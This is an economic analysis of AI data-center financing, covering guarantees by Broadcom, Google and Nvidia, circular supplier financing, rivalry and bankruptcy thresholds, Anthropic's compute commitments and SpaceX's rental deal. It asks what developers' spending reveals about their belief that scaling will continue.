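The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B comes to $660 million a year on the A2 debt once the lenders have paid it all out. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the B lenders also charge for being repaid last, a risk that would exist without any backstop. Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the special purpose company owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $32 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would recover their $30 billion from the sale, and Broadcom would pay nothing. The B lenders would get $2 billion back and lose more than half their money.

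Project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers at five sites, with a total capacity of 1.43 gigawatts. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and supplies them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Fluidstack has an initial lease of ten years. If it defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or end the lease by paying a sum that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf.

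The $3.2 billion of debt at Lake Mariner, which Google backs, pays 7.75%. That is two percentage points more than the debt Broadcom backs, though few people would consider Google the weaker guarantor. Epoch AI attributes the difference to the risk that the builders finish late and to the limits and conditions on Google's guarantee. The interest rate on a data center loan therefore depends on much more than the lender's opinion of AI.

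Anthropic got all this without paying the purchase price, so on paper it has put up far less than 20 of the 100. But it owes five years of rent on the racks, and if it failed to pay, its shareholders could lose a fast-growing company. The 6.25% threshold would suit a developer with nothing else to lose, which Anthropic no longer is. Still, the $50 billion is not money that Anthropic chose to spend on compute instead of something else.

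### What the lenders had to believe

The B lenders offer the best evidence of what investors think, because Broadcom doesn't protect them. Suppose they would have accepted 5.75% on a safe loan and expected to recover nothing after a default. The extra interest would then compensate them for a default chance of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If they expected to recover half, it would compensate them for a five-year chance of about 23%. The lenders' estimates may well be lower, since investors want a reward for taking risks on top of compensation for average losses. Either way, they think Anthropic will very probably pay.

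Anthropic could pay its rent even if scaling stopped. If the rent repays the debt in equal instalments, it comes to about $8 billion a year. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it could lose most of its customers and still pay the rent, provided it cut its other costs. But the investors arranged much of the financing in early 2026, before that growth. With sales of $9 billion a year, Anthropic would have spent nearly all its revenue on rent, so at least the B lenders were counting on fast growth. They might have expected it to come from better models or from more companies buying the existing ones.

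Suppose a lender puts the chance that Anthropic repays a loan at 88% and is sure it will repay if scaling continues. If the lender thinks Anthropic would certainly default otherwise, it must put the chance that scaling continues at 88%. If it thinks Anthropic would still repay 80% of the time, that chance falls to 40%. A lender who thinks Anthropic would repay 88% of the time without any further progress could make the loan even if it gave scaling no chance of continuing.

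Lenders also have little reason to form a view on how far scaling will go. They earn 8.5% whether Anthropic's revenue triples or just holds up, and anyone who strongly believed in better models would do better to buy shares. The protected lenders have even less reason to form a view. By accepting one percentage point above the rate on US government debt, the A1 investors have mostly shown confidence in Broadcom.

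Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, for developers including OpenAI. If they succeed, developers could expand their capacity enormously without risking much more of their own money, and that expansion would be correspondingly weaker evidence of their belief in returns to compute.

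### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

OpenAI's 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, also needed a stronger company behind it. In July 2026, Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and $350 billion of chip financing (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). By mid-August, the proposed guarantee had fallen below $120 billion and covered only half the site. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia reduced it because investors were worried about the risk. Nvidia signed the guarantee on 17 August with a limit of $105 billion, which it confirmed in its quarterly filing nine days later (Nvidia, 2026).

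Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares Nvidia's guarantee to a car lease in which someone guarantees what the car will be worth if the driver hands it back. If OpenAI defaults, the landlord, SB Energy, must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall. For example, if Nvidia had guaranteed a minimum of $12 billion for one group of buildings and a new lease was worth $9 billion, it would owe $3 billion.

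The guarantee is tied more closely to OpenAI than Dina's title suggests. According to the filing, it covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" and is triggered if the tenant defaults. It takes effect in parts, as the lease on each of nine construction phases begins. The first lease begins in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. The amount then falls over the 20 years, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October. Their combined ceiling had reached $118 billion by then.

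OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays. The State of AI rightly doubts that this offers much protection, because Nvidia would be seeking repayment from a company that had just failed to pay its rent.

The guarantee probably made a real difference to whether OpenAI could sign. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says that frontier developers are growing faster than their finances can support and can't secure such sites alone. The size of the campus therefore depends on OpenAI's plans and on what SB Energy and its lenders will finance. For the first 4.25 gigawatts, they can look to Nvidia as well as OpenAI for payment.

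### When the supplier funds the customer

In circular financing, a supplier gives, lends or guarantees money that helps its customers buy its own products. Nvidia does all three on a large scale. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and has promised $32 billion to smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. In Ohio, Nvidia (2026) announced a $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy, whose other shareholders include OpenAI.

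Nvidia denies that the Ohio guarantee is circular, arguing that OpenAI will pay the lease. OpenAI will do so if all goes well, but it plans to pay partly with investors' money, and Nvidia is one of its investors.

A supplier can invest in a developer with less confidence than an outside investor would need. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of making its products. Suppose it invests $10 in a developer, which spends the money on Nvidia chips that cost $2.50 to make. Suppose also that the shares will be worth $40 if scaling continues and nothing otherwise. To break even on average, an outside investor who paid $10 would need a 25% chance of success. Nvidia gets its $10 back through the sale, so its net cost is $2.50 and it needs only a 6.25% chance.

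This advantage disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else. It would then have made the 7.5 profit anyway, so the investment would have cost it the full 10. Because chips were so scarce in 2026, this is probably closer to the truth for much of what Nvidia sold.

Circular financing also can't account for most of the boom. Nvidia's revenue over those nine months was about $294 billion, so even if every dollar it invested had come back as a chip order, those orders would have made up only a fifth of its sales. Some of the money went to companies that finance infrastructure or do something else. Hyperscalers provided about half of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July, and they can fund their own purchases, though some of what they buy is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

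Circular deals make losses happen at the same time. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as its shares in AI companies lost value, which is why the analyst James Kisner described it to Osmonbekov as "double exposed". Its guarantees would also come due then. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve notes that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of their chips too, and warns that such companies may have more to lose in a downturn than their balance sheets suggest.

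### The guarantors' own stake

People who read the spending as evidence of belief can reply that somebody still bears the loss. Broadcom, Google and Nvidia know the industry well, and they have put their own balance sheets at risk. Nvidia's guarantee is limited to $105 billion, which is 46% of the shareholders' equity it reported in July. The $250 billion first discussed would have exceeded all of that equity. The investors who objected evidently thought the guarantee carried real risk. On this view, the spending reflects the suppliers' belief rather than the developer's, and an observer should ask what the suppliers know.

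Nvidia has a lot to gain from giving the guarantees, even though they cost it something. It expects $150–200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips at the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio. At a 75% margin, that is a gross profit of $112–150 billion, more than the most it could lose on the guarantee. Nvidia could still come out slightly ahead if OpenAI filled the site with one generation of chips, defaulted on every building and left behind a campus nobody wanted. This would require that someone other than Nvidia had paid for the chips and that Nvidia would not have made the same sales elsewhere.

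Whether the guarantee brings Nvidia extra sales depends on what is in short supply. Nvidia argues that land, power and buildings now limit how fast AI data centers can be built. If so, the guarantee lets Nvidia sell chips that would otherwise have gone unsold, and Nvidia would need only modest confidence in OpenAI to offer it. If chips are the tighter limit, Nvidia could sell them to others without guaranteeing anything, so its willingness to risk $105 billion is much stronger evidence that it expects demand to last. In either case, Nvidia also benefits because the guarantee keeps rival chips out of the site, with limited exceptions.

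Nvidia needs to believe that somebody will want the Ohio site for much of the next 20 years. This is a belief about demand for compute, which need not come from larger training runs. Nvidia itself argues that another cloud company or developer could take over the capacity. But OpenAI is most likely to default when the whole industry is short of customers, which is also when another company would be hardest to find.

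Nvidia has yet to decide whether to guarantee the remaining 3.75 gigawatts, and it can wait to see how OpenAI pays for the early phases and how easily other tenants could fill them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts in November that deciding whether to finance a customer's data center takes "a lot of work". If Nvidia gave a second guarantee once chips were plentiful and OpenAI had a record of paying its rent, outsiders would learn more about Nvidia's expectations than they did from the first.

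## Rivalry and the fear of bankruptcy

A company can also lose money by not building. Take the data center that costs 100 and returns 400 if scaling continues. Suppose the company already has a business worth 400, and that it would lose this business to better-equipped rivals if scaling continued and it had not built. Building is then worthwhile if

400p − 100 > −400p, or p > 12.5%.

Rivalry has halved the threshold. An observer who overlooked it would conclude from the finished building that the company gave scaling at least a 25% chance, when the company might have given it only 15%. Unlike existing demand, though, this kind of rivalry can't reduce the threshold to zero, because a company that was sure scaling had stopped would have no reason to fear a rival's larger training runs.

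Fear of bankruptcy has the opposite effect. A developer that could not survive a mistake may buy less compute than its beliefs would justify, so its spending can make it look less confident in returns to compute than it is.

### Pichai and Zuckerberg on underinvesting

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the rivalry argument on an earnings call in July 2024. He told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing", and added that Alphabet could find other uses for the infrastructure if it built too much. Those other uses lower the threshold further. If they would earn back 80 of the 100 when scaling failed, building would make sense for Alphabet at any p above about 2.8%. Someone could therefore agree with everything Pichai said and still think scaling had probably ended.

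Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case on the podcast *Access* in September 2025. He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five, he argued, Meta would be badly placed in the most important technology of the time. That would mostly be a missed gain, which the 25% threshold already includes because a company that stays out forgoes the 400. Only losing existing business would lower the threshold. AI assistants threaten Alphabet's search advertising more directly than they threaten Instagram, so the same spending is probably better evidence of Zuckerberg's belief in returns to compute than of Pichai's.

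Neither man scaled back his plans in 2026. In January Zuckerberg said that Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds or more over time. In February Pichai told analysts that his biggest worry was getting enough compute capacity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, which could threaten Anthropic's lead. Alphabet raised its capex guidance in July, and Meta kept spending after its free cash flow turned negative.

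Frontier developers also compare themselves by compute. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a letter presenting its compute capacity as its advantage over Anthropic. The letter shows that developers expect investors to judge them partly on how much compute they have. A week later Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to five gigawatts from Amazon. The letter can't have caused that deal, because companies don't negotiate contracts of that size in a week.

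### Building when neither company wants to

Rivalry can lead two companies to build even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose A and B each face the choice above and believe scaling has a 20% chance of continuing. If only A builds and scaling continues, A earns the new 400 and also takes the 400 of business that B loses. The table gives their expected profits.

| | B builds | B holds back |
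|---|---|---|
| A builds | A −20, B −20 | A +60, B −80 |
| A holds back | A −80, B +60 | A 0, B 0 |

If B builds, A loses 20 by building and 80 by holding back. If B holds back, A gains 60 by building and nothing by holding back. A is therefore better off building, whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so both build and each loses 20 on average. Both also build at a loss at any other p between 12.5% and 25%. Above 25%, both companies expect to gain even if both build, but an outsider sees the same two data centers in either case.

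The outcome depends on who gets B's customers. If they would go to a third company, A would lose 20 by building alone, so it would hold back as long as it trusted B to do the same. Both companies might then build only because each expected the other to, and an outsider would learn more from their spending about those expectations than about scaling.

### When failure would end the company

Now leave rivalry aside and suppose that failure would cost a further 200, because the company could not pay its bills and its owners would lose the rest of the business. It should build if

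400p − 100 − 200(1 − p) > 0, or p > 50%.

A company that gave scaling a 45% chance of succeeding would decline to build, although it would have built if it could have survived the loss. Also including the threat from rivals lowers the threshold to 30%, which is close to the original 25% only because of the numbers used here.

Fear of bankruptcy discourages only purchases large enough to sink the company, so it limits how much a developer buys more than whether it buys at all. It also affects some companies far more than others. Alphabet could write off a gigawatt site at a cost of around $55 billion and stay in business. Anthropic, with annualized sales of less than $9 billion in late 2025, could not have done so. Backstops and leases reduce the upfront cost, but a developer still has to pay the rent. If both companies had bought the same gigawatt entirely at their own risk, Anthropic would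 have needed considerably more confidence in the returns.

### Patel's question to Amodei

Dwarkesh Patel published his interview with Dario Amodei on 13 February 2026, just after the hyperscalers had surprised investors with the size of their spending plans (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Amodei had been describing Anthropic's approach as more responsible than its competitors', which Patel found hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecasts. Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI that can match Nobel Prize winners, at 90% within ten years. He also had a hunch, at roughly 50/50, that it would take one to three years. Patel thought such a system would be worth trillions of dollars a year, and that anyone who expected it that soon should want the biggest data center they could get.

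Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly it would bring in money. Trillions in revenue might follow the technology by a year or two, or even five, though he doubted it would take five. An AI might invent a cure quickly, but people would still have to manufacture it and get it through regulators. The first Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Companies adopt Anthropic's coding tool faster than they adopt most software, but they still have to get legal approval and set it up for their staff.

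A developer has to reserve a data center one or two years before it opens. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. In theory, Anthropic could commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year from then on, or $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said that if it did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy.

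If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the bill. If tenfold growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion, a tenth of the bill.

The example is somewhat loaded, because a company that spends all its forecast revenue on compute makes no profit even if the forecast is right. But the $800 billion case is less exaggerated than it sounds. It leaves a gap of $200 billion a year before staff costs, and Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, even after a remarkable run of fundraising. A smaller order would not have been safe either, since with a bill of $300 billion a year, Anthropic would be $50 billion short at fivefold growth and $200 billion short if its growth came a year late.

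Patel objected that real geniuses would not have to wait for customers. He said that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research for Anthropic. Amodei asked whether there was substantially more to gain from buying $1 trillion of compute a year than from buying $300 billion. Patel answered, "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is." Amodei conceded that there was some gain but said that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

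On the 2020 scaling curve, increasing compute from $300 billion to $1 trillion would cut the reducible loss by about 6%, which supports Amodei if the compute is for a larger training run. The curve doesn't measure what the extra geniuses would be worth, because they would come from running more copies of a model rather than training a better one. Amodei's stronger answer to Patel is that an AI research staff's discoveries may be enormously valuable, but the developer has to pay for its compute before they bring in revenue.

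If Anthropic's revenue came late, investors could cover the rent until it arrived, provided they agreed with Amodei that it would. A company can usually borrow a year's costs if its revenue is certain to arrive a year late. Anthropic's fear of bankruptcy therefore depends partly on what Amodei expects investors to believe if revenue disappoints, and they would probably be most sceptical when Anthropic needed their money.

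### A purchase that fits one year or ten

Patel objected that Amodei's purchases would suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from earning trillions of dollars. Amodei answered, "That's just not my view." He found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions before 2030. In the slowest case he considered plausible, revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions by 2028, when the geniuses arrived, and would take two more years to reach the trillions.

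Patel learned from that answer what Amodei believed, but not whether someone with a ten-year forecast would have bought less. Both would decline the trillion-dollar order because of the bankruptcy threshold. Suppose Amodei gave even odds that the technology would arrive in time, and even odds that revenue would then follow fast enough. The chance of both is 25%, well below the 50% needed. Someone expecting a ten-year wait might put it at 2%. An outsider who saw either of them decline would learn only that they put the chance below 50%.

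Amodei was right about what Anthropic should do, and Patel about what outsiders could infer from it. Anthropic's restraint in buying compute was not evidence that Amodei privately doubted his forecast, but the compute it did buy could not confirm the forecast either. People who cite Anthropic's spending as proof that it expects a "country of geniuses" within a few years are relying on Amodei's word for the timing.

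Amodei also estimated that the industry as a whole would build 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and triple that amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year, about what Patel thought the forecast required. But nobody has ordered most of those gigawatts, and the projection may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The electricity those chips need must have grown more slowly, because newer chips do more work per watt.

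At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). How cautious Anthropic was depends on what he meant. If he meant that the company buys only enough compute for that scenario, it would expect about a 90% chance of running short.

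That would be extreme by Amodei's own simplified figures. A dollar of compute for serving customers brings in three dollars of revenue, a profit of two, if the customers turn up. If they don't, the company loses the dollar. A company that could afford to be wrong should keep buying until the chance that the next dollar goes to waste reaches

2 / (2 + 1) = 67%.

The developer would then have enough compute for all but the best third of outcomes. Buying enough for just the worst 10% would make sense only if each wasted dollar were as bad for the developer as losing $18.

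He more likely meant that Anthropic should still be able to pay its bills at the 10th percentile. This would fit what he told Patel, that Anthropic had bought enough compute to benefit from "pretty strong upside worlds" and that things would have to go pretty badly before it was in financial trouble. If a company follows such a rule, its contracts reveal how bad it thinks a 10th-percentile outcome would be, but not its central forecast, which could be twice or 50 times as high without changing what it signs.

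In 2026 Anthropic ran short of compute, the opposite of the problem Amodei had feared, and had to pay extra for short-term contracts. Amodei had guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat that year, but Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $80 billion at the end of October. Tenfold yearly growth from $10 billion would have brought it to about $68 billion by then.

### From caution to $900 billion

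Eight months after the interview, Anthropic filed its S-1 with compute commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Other totals from the filing are lower because they include fewer of the commitments. Forlini gives $542–567 billion for compute and infrastructure. She separately lists $125.2 billion in rent, before interest, for Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners build and manage data centers and Anthropic leases computing equipment for five years. Kahn gives a total of up to $750 billion, including chip leases. The newest figure, from a 10 November amendment, is $900.9 billion for all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations. Most of that amount is for compute.

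At least $276.2 billion of it is due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Of that, $121.3 billion is for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver, so it would owe less if they built less than they promised.

Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. Kahn reports that businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has been offering them discounts for signing multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. It also tells investors that it expects its growth to slow. This is the same mismatch that Amodei had described to Patel, but much larger.

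Revenue growth explains most of this apparent reversal. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of American infrastructure and promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Those two plans alone came to about nine times its annualized sales. The $900.9 billion is about 11 times the $80 billion that Sacra estimates for October 2026. Anthropic does not seem to have become much bolder relative to its size, though the comparison is rough because the 2025 total leaves out older cloud contracts and includes a plan that was not yet binding.

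The timing of the payments also makes them less daring than the total suggests:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

EconoTimes gives the amounts due in the first 12 months and by the end of 2030, and the other figures follow by subtraction. If Anthropic's sales grew by 30% a year from $80 billion, they would average about $165 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, enough to pay for the compute with some left for staff. A software company with good products could plan for that growth without expecting a "country of geniuses". If sales stayed at $80 billion, Anthropic would run out of cash and fail. The commitments are good evidence that it expects substantial further revenue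 growth, but meeting them wouldn't require the trillions in revenue that Amodei predicts before 2030.

They don't count against his prediction either. Anthropic can order compute for 2030 as late as 2028, and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has contracted for.

Anthropic's finances had also changed. Its $131 billion on hand would cover nearly two years of compute at the next 12 months' rate of spending, so one bad year is much less dangerous than it was in February. If a reserve that large halved the chance that a failed project would destroy the company, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 50% to 40%, even if nobody's view of scaling had changed.

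Anthropic's belief in returns to compute may have risen too. The company now says it may soon reach the point where AI has dramatically accelerated progress, and its managers presumably take that into account when they buy compute. Rivalry gives them another reason to sign contracts early. In its S-1, quoted by Forlini, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that its suppliers, which need chips for their own AI products, could put themselves first. But with the same forecasts Amodei gave Patel, higher revenue and more cash would have justified most of the new contracts. The jump from tens of billions to $900 billion is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's researchers became more optimistic.

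### SpaceX's contract with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic also became the biggest customer of a competitor, SpaceX, which owns xAI. Under the original terms in SpaceX's filing, quoted on the programmer Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026).

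Those terms are out of date. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare the two companies' filings:

| | June 2026, SpaceX | October 2026, Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice | After three months | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

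Anthropic expects full delivery in December. If it gave notice as early as possible, its two agreements would end in early April and at the end of May 2027. Anthropic is therefore committed to paying the full fee for only four to six months, which comes to $12–19 billion, or 10–15% of the headline total.

SpaceX seems to have insisted on the short contract, though one might also suit a developer that believed in returns to compute but was unsure of the timing. It would let Anthropic serve a surge of customers without betting the company on 2029. Elon Musk wrote in May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX's lawyers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, that SpaceX had negotiated the right to leave for the sake of flexibility. Cape Fear Advisors explain that the lawyers had another reason to stress that right. A company has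 to publish a contract on which its business substantially depends, and SpaceX argued that an agreement either side could end so easily did not qualify.

In November, reports said Anthropic might stop renting SpaceX's computing capacity after the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back but that the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that he later said Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts. SpaceX would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, since it attracts other customers.

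### Renting chips to a rival

Building a data center shows that a company's belief in scaling is above some minimum, and renting one out shows that it is below some maximum, because the company would keep chips that it expected to be worth more to its own models than the rent. SpaceX's June contract covered about 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $5.30 per chip per hour, compared with the $2–3 an hour that an older H100 might cost. That rent sets a high maximum, since SpaceX could have accepted it even if it thought each chip was quite valuable for training Grok.

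The first chips it rented out were also poorly suited to training. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had tried to link the original Memphis site to two campuses more than ten miles away and found the connections too slow. The site had an aging network and several generations of chips, while the newer campuses use one kind throughout. SpaceX moved its training to Colossus 2, but the original site could still serve models to users well. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX's stated aim of earning money from "unused compute capacity" and reports that Anthropic would use the chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers.

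This explains the original deal better than its expansion. By June the contract included capacity at Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5, and by October the monthly fee had more than doubled. SpaceX had evidently decided that some of its good chips were also worth more rented to Anthropic than used for Grok.

It could decide that and still believe in returns to compute, because the rent can pay for newer chips. Anthropic's payments of $3.1 billion a month come to about $37 billion a year, which before running costs would pay for about two thirds of a new gigawatt site. In the meantime, under the 2020 scaling law, training the next model with half as much compute would raise its reducible loss by only about 3.5%.

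SpaceX does appear to be spending on that scale. It expected $35–40 billion of capex in the last quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), though this includes rockets and satellites. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September and that Musk was confident of adding around ten more in 2027. It is less clear what SpaceX will use the new capacity for. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports AI revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid about $5 billion that quarter, equal to around two thirds of that revenue. Musk thinks Anthropic might want 10 gigawatts, which would take up the whole expansion. SpaceX's spending therefore increasingly reflects what it expects developers to pay for compute, and less how much it expects compute to improve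 Grok.

The deal is stronger evidence against the narrower belief that whoever has the most compute will win everything. A developer that believed this would not strengthen a leading competitor for $37 billion a year unless it was desperate for cash or thought the competitor could easily get the chips elsewhere. Anthropic could not easily have gotten them elsewhere during a shortage. SpaceX seems to think either that several companies can survive the race or that Grok is too far behind for these chips to matter.

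Google's position is similar, but harder to attribute to a weak model or an unsuitable building. It trains Gemini, one of the strongest models, and has sold $121.3 billion of future computing to Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains if Claude does well, and it can use the income to build more for itself. But Google would not have signed if Pichai thought every available chip would do more for Gemini than Anthropic's money could do for Alphabet.

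## Whether the developers' belief is good evidence that scaling will continue

Even if the spending proved that AI developers believe in returns to compute, outsiders would still have to decide whether to share that belief. Developers have better information than anyone else, but they can still be too optimistic, and they can copy one another.

### What insiders can see

Developers use their models for months before release and run many small experiments to learn how performance changes with compute. They also have private tests. OpenAI, for example, measures how well a pretrained model predicts the company's own code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff calling this their best test, because the code is not on the internet and a model can't have memorized it.

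Outsiders first saw OpenAI's pretraining results when Pachocki published them in November 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI had therefore known for months that its pretraining was improving quickly, while outsiders could judge only from the finished products, so it made sense to defer to the insiders during that period.

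The earlier part of the curve gives less reason to defer to developers. OpenAI launched Stargate and drew up its $1.4 trillion plan when, by its own measurements, loss had barely moved since GPT-4, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It may have relied on its RL results, or expected to fix its pretraining. The pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, and that this was largely public knowledge. If so, attentive outsiders knew almost as much about this as OpenAI did.

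The curve also leaves out compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much OpenAI gains by using more. OpenAI's researchers presumably have that chart, so they know something important about returns to compute that outsiders don't. The companies that pay for the buildings may not know it either. Oracle trains no frontier model, and its capital spending depends on what its tenants tell it and agree to pay.

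Pachocki has also made a forecast that outsiders can check. He expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches 0.68–0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 had already started producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the pace since February, compared with about three years at the old pace.

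### Optimists and overconfident executives

Suppose 100 competent people estimate the chance that scaling will continue. The best estimate from all the evidence is 30%, and their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the five most optimistic start AI companies, their average estimate will be about 61%, even though none of them has been careless or dishonest. Staff are likely to be optimistic for a similar reason, because someone who doubts scaling has less reason to join.

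Insiders expect faster progress than other people. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, April 2025) reported that Amodei thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected automating all remote work to take about 20 years. William Nordhaus thought transformative AI might be more than 100 years away.

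Selection can also favor people who are right. Amodei wrote down his hypothesis about compute in 2017, when it was much less popular, and the results have mostly supported it. But researchers backed many approaches in 2017, and whoever had backed the one that worked might now be running a large company. One successful bet doesn't show how well Amodei will judge the next ten years.

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence in how chief executives handle their own money. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), they studied 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994. An executive whose salary and reputation already depend on one company should usually cash in stock options once they have gained enough value. Malmendier and Tate classed those who kept them as overconfident. Their companies were more likely than others to increase investment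 when they had spare cash and cut it when they didn't. This is consistent with executives overrating their projects and thinking outside investors undervalue them. In a 2008 paper on mergers, Malmendier and Tate found that such executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition.

The pattern fits the hyperscalers at the start of the boom, when they had plenty of spare cash. It fits less well now that Meta has kept spending with negative free cash flow, although an overconfident executive would rather borrow than sell shares. Zuckerberg needs the votes from his large shareholding to control Meta, so the shareholding isn't a sign of overconfidence. The research is a reason for outsiders to discount what executives believe, but they can't use it to tell which AI executives are overconfident.

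### Five builders, fewer witnesses

Five hyperscalers building at once may reflect one judgment rather than five, because managers can have reason to copy each other. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein model managers of two kinds. Some receive useful information and others receive noise, and nobody knows which kind a manager is. Managers with useful information tend to agree because they are all observing the same truth, so agreeing with others makes a manager look well informed. Failing along with everyone else also does less damage to a manager's reputation than failing alone, because the blame is shared. A manager who decides second may therefore copy the first, even when their own information points the other way.

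Suppose each company runs a test that comes out favorably 70% of the time if scaling will continue and 30% of the time if it won't. An observer who starts at even odds should be 70% confident that scaling will continue after one favorable result, and almost 99% confident after five independent ones. But if four of the companies built data centers only because the first did, all five data centers together justify no more than 70% confidence.

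The hyperscalers' investments are probably closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because several of them rely on the same two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers also move between companies and read the same papers. But the developers run their own experiments, so a second developer's measurements are better evidence about scaling than another hyperscaler's capital spending. Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models that also falls, and two independent results would bring the observer in the example to 84%.

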